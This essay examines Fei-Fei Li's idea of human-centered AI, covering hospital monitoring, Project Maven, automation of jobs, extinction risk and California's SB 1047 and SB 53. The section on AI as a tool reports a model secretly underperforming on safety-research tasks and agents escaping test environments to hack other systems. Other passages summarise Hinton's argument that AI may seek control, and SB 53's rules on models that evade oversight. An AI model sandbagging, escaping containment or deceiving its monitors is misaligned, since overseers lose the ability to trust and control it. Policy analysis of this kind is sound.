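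Serena Yeung and colleagues, again with Li and Milstein, used seven similar sensors in an intensive care unit to identify when patients moved in or out of a bed or chair. They reported in 2019 that the program detected 87.2% of these movements but correctly counted the staff helping only 68.8% of the time. Li has suggested that AI could also notice when a patient falls and alert someone. That is a clearer case of augmentation than the hand-washing system, because the alert brings help when no nurse is in the room.

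The sensors can compromise privacy even without recording faces. A hospital knows who was on shift and which patient was in which bed, so it can often work out who a shape is. The sensors also record visitors, and patients when they are undressed or confused. A very sick patient is in no position to refuse, and a nurse may not feel free to. There is also pressure to monitor more. In November 2026, Stanford HAI announced a video system that monitors intensive-care patients around the clock for early signs of delirium. A hospital could better protect privacy by deleting the images quickly and keeping only each ward's overall hand-washing rate, but then it couldn't remind the doctor who forgot.

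### Project Maven and war

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google's contract to work on it became public in 2018 and set off a revolt among its employees. The New York Times then published some of Li's internal emails. She had backed the deal but told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" in the announcement, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. The Times also quoted her as wanting to protect the "very positive images" Google Cloud had built up, including its talk of "Humanistic AI". She wrote this in September 2017, six months before the op-ed. So Li was treating an early version of human-centered AI at least partly as a reputation to protect.

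When the emails came out, she told the Times that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponize AI. The two positions are compatible if she believed labeling objects in drone footage didn't weaponize AI. Many of her colleagues thought it did, since the military could use the labels to choose targets. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

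Maven is a hard case for Li's approach because it fits the goal of augmenting people. Analysts had more footage than they could watch, and the software was supposed to help them. The phrase "enhancing us, not replacing us" doesn't cover what the enhanced person is doing, or to whom. Any objection has to come from the goal of considering AI's effects on people, and people already disagreed about those effects, such as whether better footage would spare civilians or lead to more strikes.

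In an interview that Fortune previewed in November 2026, shortly after Li joined AMD, Walter Isaacson asked her whether military use of AI or technology companies' refusal to serve national security was more dangerous. She said that there was no "singular answer" and that expecting any tool to stay out of defense was "hardly pragmatic and realistic". She added that people sometimes need AI to defend peace and sometimes need to control it to avoid hurting people unnecessarily.

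The shift Gioino describes is smaller than it looks, because in 2018 Li was talking about what she would work on herself, and in 2026 she was mostly predicting what armies will do. But Isaacson had asked what companies should do, and a prediction doesn't answer that. She could have named a condition, such as requiring a person to approve every strike, without taking a side on the whole industry. Human-centered AI is supposed to guide development "at each step", so it should offer some guidance on military use.

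### "Augment, not replace"

Li has used the phrase "human-centered AI" in at least two ways. Sometimes she seems to use it to describe AI. 文婷 (2026), in *李飞飞最新访谈* ("Fei-Fei Li's latest interview"), reports that she asked on the Huberman Lab podcast how AI could possibly replace people. More often she uses it to express a hope for AI. In another interview, which 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) published in Chinese translation, she says she wants the public to stop using the word "replace" about AI and to think of it as enhancing people, then adds that this is at least what she hopes AI will be.

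The idea that AI augments people rather than replacing them is wrong as a description. Li's own hand-washing system does a job that hospitals pay human monitors to do. In 2018 she expected machines to take over the repetitive and dangerous parts of jobs and leave people the "creative, intellectual and emotional roles", but AI has since moved well into intellectual work. More than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use, according to research by Daniel Ho that Stanford HAI highlights. This augments what people who could never afford a lawyer can do, but a paralegal might see it as replacement.

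Augmenting each worker can also mean employing fewer of them. If ten people at an insurer each process 100 claims a week, and an AI tool raises that to 125, eight people can process the same total.

people needed = total claims ÷ claims per person = 1,000 ÷ 125 = 8

The tool augments everyone who uses it, but the insurer can still dismiss two of them. All ten jobs are safe only if the number of claims also grows by a quarter. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs HAI's Digital Economy Lab, thinks companies often overlook that kind of growth. In an article listed by Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), he calls it a fallacy that AI raises productivity only "by removing labor costs".

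The best evidence on the distinction between automating and augmenting work comes from the same lab. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks, and employment didn't fall similarly where they used it mainly to augment their work. This supports Li's view that the choice between the two matters, though it can't prove that AI caused the decline. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings studied the whole US workforce that autumn and found no discernible disruption. In November 2026 Stanford HAI reported that newer AI Index data show more uneven effects on the labor market than previously thought.

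So "augment, not replace" makes most sense as a useful goal, though it can conflict with Li's wish for more humanlike AI. In his essay *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argued that machines designed to match people tend to become substitutes for them, which weakens workers' bargaining power. Li's partial answer, which she gave to New America, is that AI needn't mimic people, and that machines should do what they are best at while understanding people well enough to work with them. But a machine that understands people that well may also be better at doing their jobs.

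Human-centered AI, as Li describes it, isn't yet a rule that a company could break. Hollywood writers won such rules in a 2023 contract, which bars studios from requiring them to use AI or treating AI as the writer of a script. Li hasn't proposed anything similar for other workers. She has long accepted that some jobs will disappear. In 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of her Hoover Institution interview, she warns that rising productivity doesn't by itself spread wealth or opportunity, and she is especially troubled that teachers are being left behind. She proposes public money for universities and the public sector, which would help people adapt but wouldn't stop an employer from replacing them.

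## Present harms and the risk of extinction

In November 2023, the month her memoir came out, Li told the Guardian that she respected the concern about existential risk but was more worried about risks that are already here. Around the same time, in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, she disagreed with Hinton because she thought other risks were more pressing.

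She soon became more dismissive. At a Bloomberg summit in May 2024, she said the fear of extinction was "blown out of control" and "belongs to the world of sci-fi", according to Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*. She added that there was nothing wrong with pondering it, but that disinformation, job losses and privacy were "true social risks". In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, she set out three principles for AI policy in the Financial Times, the first being that it should rest on science, not science fiction. TechCrunch's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on science, not science fiction* summarizes all three.

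Her latest criticism came in August 2026, on Bloomberg's interview program *The Circuit*. According to a Chinese account by NetEase, she named no company but objected to Silicon Valley's talk of human extinction and of AI ruling people, which she thinks distracts from real policy work. She also said that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous.

Li has moved between two positions here. In 2023 she ranked risks by urgency, which leaves room for work on all of them. Since 2024 she has also implied that extinction isn't a realistic prospect, which is a much stronger claim, and none of these statements includes an estimate of how likely it is. She hasn't set out her reasoning in one place, but it comes down to four claims:

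1. AI is a tool without intentions of its own.
2. The harms people already suffer are more urgent than a possible extinction.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms.
4. Rules should therefore target the uses of AI and protect open models.

### AI as a tool

Li made the first claim to Issues in Science and Technology, saying "AI is a tool, and its values are human values." In the Financial Times she wrote that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. She explained why in an interview with Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, which 凤凰网 published in October 2026. She said today's models are pattern matchers that make predictions from the data they have seen, and that she sees nothing in their behavior that this mathematical explanation leaves out. She added that awareness also has a lot to do with having a body, which an algorithm lacks.

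She may be right about consciousness, but a system can be dangerous without it. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without feeling anything about winning. An agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can learn to deceive people if developers train it to score well on some goal and deception raises the score. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. That behavior has a mathematical explanation too, but nobody has found the exact cause.

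Li made a different argument in a 2024 talk. The Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024) paraphrases her as saying that exaggerated talk of existential harm ignores the fact that AI is a physical system, which sits in data centers and is tied to human society. This seems to imply that people can always switch it off. But they can do so only if they notice a problem in time, and a program with network access can act far outside the data center where it runs. A December 2026 Reuters story notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

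The claim that AI is a tool works better as a claim about responsibility. OpenAI built and trained GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI should answer for what the model does, and calling it a tool makes that responsibility hard to avoid. This is a reason for courts to treat AI as a tool, but not a reason to expect it to behave like one. The comparison is especially strained in war. Gioino reports that in the Isaacson interview, Li placed AI in a line of tools running from stones and knives to gunpowder and the airplane. An autonomous weapon can choose its own target, which none of those tools can do.

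### Which risk is more urgent

The victims of present harms can be identified without a forecast. Li knows this from the offensive labels in ImageNet. Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley who shares her priorities, gave another example in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. An ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy showed white spots that doctors read as a sign of Down syndrome. Jordan discovered that the study behind this rule had used a lower-resolution machine, and concluded that the spots were probably noise. He and his wife declined the follow-up test, which carries a risk of miscarriage. Other couples must have accepted it, and he reckoned that some had lost healthy pregnancies because the statistics were misapplied.

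Hinton makes the opposing case. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and that October he and Li discussed responsible AI onstage in Toronto. He argues that having more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek control whatever its designers told it to do. Digital copies of one model can also pool what each of them learns, which people can't do, so such systems may overtake us quickly. If people lose control to them, they won't get a second chance. On this view, the urgency of a harm depends on when it begins, how long it takes to prevent, and whether anyone can repair the damage.

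Multiplying the probability by the loss shows why even a small chance could matter. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a thousand:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 people = 8,000,000 expected deaths

Hinton's own estimate, in December 2024, was 10% to 20% within thirty years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that year that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, and a big enough imagined loss can justify almost anything. This is a good objection to relying on the figure of eight million, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Li needs to show something close to that to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

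Experts still disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Hinton said in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he had expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control, Forbes Australia reported. A month earlier Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, so deferring to the most eminent researcher doesn't settle the question.

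Li's view is most defensible in the form she gave it in 2023. Some of what she wants would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Researchers who can test a model for bias without asking its developer's permission can also test whether it helps people make bioweapons or evades monitoring. The two agendas conflict mainly when they compete for money, legislators' time or public attention.

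### Does extinction talk distract people?

Li believes present harms and the risk of extinction compete for attention. At a Bloomberg event in June 2026, she complained that "doomism" and utopian hype were taking up all the attention and leaving a void "where real people live", according to CEOInterviews' *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse*.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic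 headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against individuals having a fixed supply of worry, but weaker evidence about the void Li describes. A reader can care about both bias and extinction, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. A few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

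Legislators' actions don't fit the distraction claim very well either. In 2024, California's legislature spent months on SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, and in the same session passed several bills against deepfakes, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed. Attention can also move away from existential risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* notes that this happened among policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years of conferences on AI safety. Li gave the summit's opening speech.

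Others make the harsher complaint that companies promote fear of extinction for their own benefit. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, calls the companies' approach "a ploy for regulatory capture" that lets them avoid liability under existing laws. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng, a machine-learning researcher, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the warnings were a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with this theory.

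Li has lately begun to worry about public hostility to AI as well as neglected harms. She told Bloomberg that "everybody loses" if the United States doesn't show a positive attitude toward AI, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026), which also cites Pew figures showing that half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI in daily life. Li partly blames scientists for communicating badly. She also told *The Circuit* that AI takes away people's dignity and agency when it is about to replace them at work. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that warnings aren't the main cause of the fear, and that the industry deserves more criticism for failing to deliver the benefits it promised, NetEase reports. If people fear for their jobs, as Li says, less talk of extinction won't reassure them much.

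### SB 1047

At the 2024 Bloomberg summit, Li said she would rather regulate AI where "rubber meets the road", in areas such as healthcare, transportation and finance, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li's Insights on AI*. Such rules govern how a hospital or bank uses a model, not the model itself. She also wants to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because universities can't afford to build their own. In Paris she warned about resources concentrating in a few companies, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape AI rules*.

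Rules on use can't prevent some of the dangers of releasing a model. Someone who downloads one to help build a weapon won't follow the rules, and the developer can't take the download back. Bengio gives the example of an open model that people used on a massive scale to make child pornography, against the developer's terms. Li could answer that closed models are dangerous too, because outsiders can't examine them and have to trust the company.

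California's SB 1047 tested these views in practice. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Li (2024) raised several objections on August 6 in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, and Bengio (2024) answered her nine days later in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*.

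Li wrote that if anyone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable too, and that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" can't predict every use. This was largely wrong. The bill was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train, which budding coders don't build, and the final text held developers liable for failing to take reasonable care against critical harms, not for every misuse. Wiener argued that people could already sue careless developers under ordinary tort law. Li did have a point about modified models. The original developer stayed responsible for them unless someone spent at least $10 million on the modifications, and a company that has published its model's weights can't supervise what others do with them. Her complaint was also fairer as a criticism of the version she was responding to, because legislators softened the bill later that month. They removed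 criminal penalties and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

Li was most clearly mistaken about the "kill switch". She feared that programmers would stop building on open models if someone could delete them at any time. But as Bengio pointed out, the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception written for open-source developers, so a copy on a student's computer would have kept running.

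Li also predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, though she conceded that no academic model reached the threshold. She had told the Bloomberg audience that Stanford's language-processing lab had 64 graphics processors. Suppose each one managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a good rate for the best chips of 2024:

10²⁶ ÷ (64 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.9 billion seconds, or about 124 years

Her better argument was that the bill might hurt universities indirectly, by making companies less willing to release the open-weight models that academics study. The largest that summer, Meta's Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, which was below the bill's threshold, but a successor might have exceeded it. Nobody can say whether Meta would have withheld that successor. Li ended the same argument by calling for more public investment in AI, but she didn't mention that SB 1047 would also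 have started planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

Li wrote that, "most alarmingly", the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. That is true, but California dealt with deepfakes in separate laws. She also called the bill's threshold arbitrary. Any numerical limit is somewhat arbitrary, but this one excluded the small developers she was defending.

Critics pointed out that Li had a stake in the outcome. According to Fortune's profile of her, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, was one of the lead investors in the first $230 million that her start-up, World Labs, raised. The author bio on her op-ed doesn't mention the company, although Fortune did tell readers that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's reply. Li had criticized California's bills in May, before the op-ed but after Reuters reported that she was building a start-up,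 so the timing doesn't settle whether her investors influenced her. She should have disclosed the connection, even though the bill probably wouldn't have applied to World Labs any time soon and her concern for universities is much older than the company.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered large models even when people used them for harmless tasks, but left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. The same day, he announced that Li would help the state design better rules.

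### The California report and SB 53

Li led the resulting working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version that June. In the draft, it advised lawmakers to consider risks that "have not yet been observed in the world", reasoning that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The group considered it uncertain whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but wrote that if they are, "the stakes and costs for inaction" are extremely high. In the final version, it warned of "potentially irreversible harms".

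This is hard to reconcile with what Li says in interviews. A month before the draft, she had told policymakers to concentrate on AI as it is and to avoid far-fetched scenarios. The working group instead argued, as Hinton's side does, from stakes that are uncertain but extreme. The report had three leaders and many contributors, so it needn't match Li's opinions in every line, and it doesn't call extinction likely. It also mostly recommended ways of gathering evidence, such as disclosure by developers, testing by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A person who thinks the extreme risks are speculative can support all of these as ways to find out whether the risks are real. But then extinction is a question for science to investigate, and Li's contrast between science and science fiction no longer excludes it.

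Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
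| Safety plan | Required and published | Required and published |
| Shutdown ability | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
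| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 meets several of Li's objections. It requires no kill switch and imposes no duty of reasonable care, and its revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties even if they train very large models. But it keeps the computing threshold that she had called arbitrary. On outside testing, it is also weaker than the report, since developers must describe how they use independent evaluators but don't have to hire any.

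Still, SB 53 regulates models as well as their uses, and it addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report any model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.
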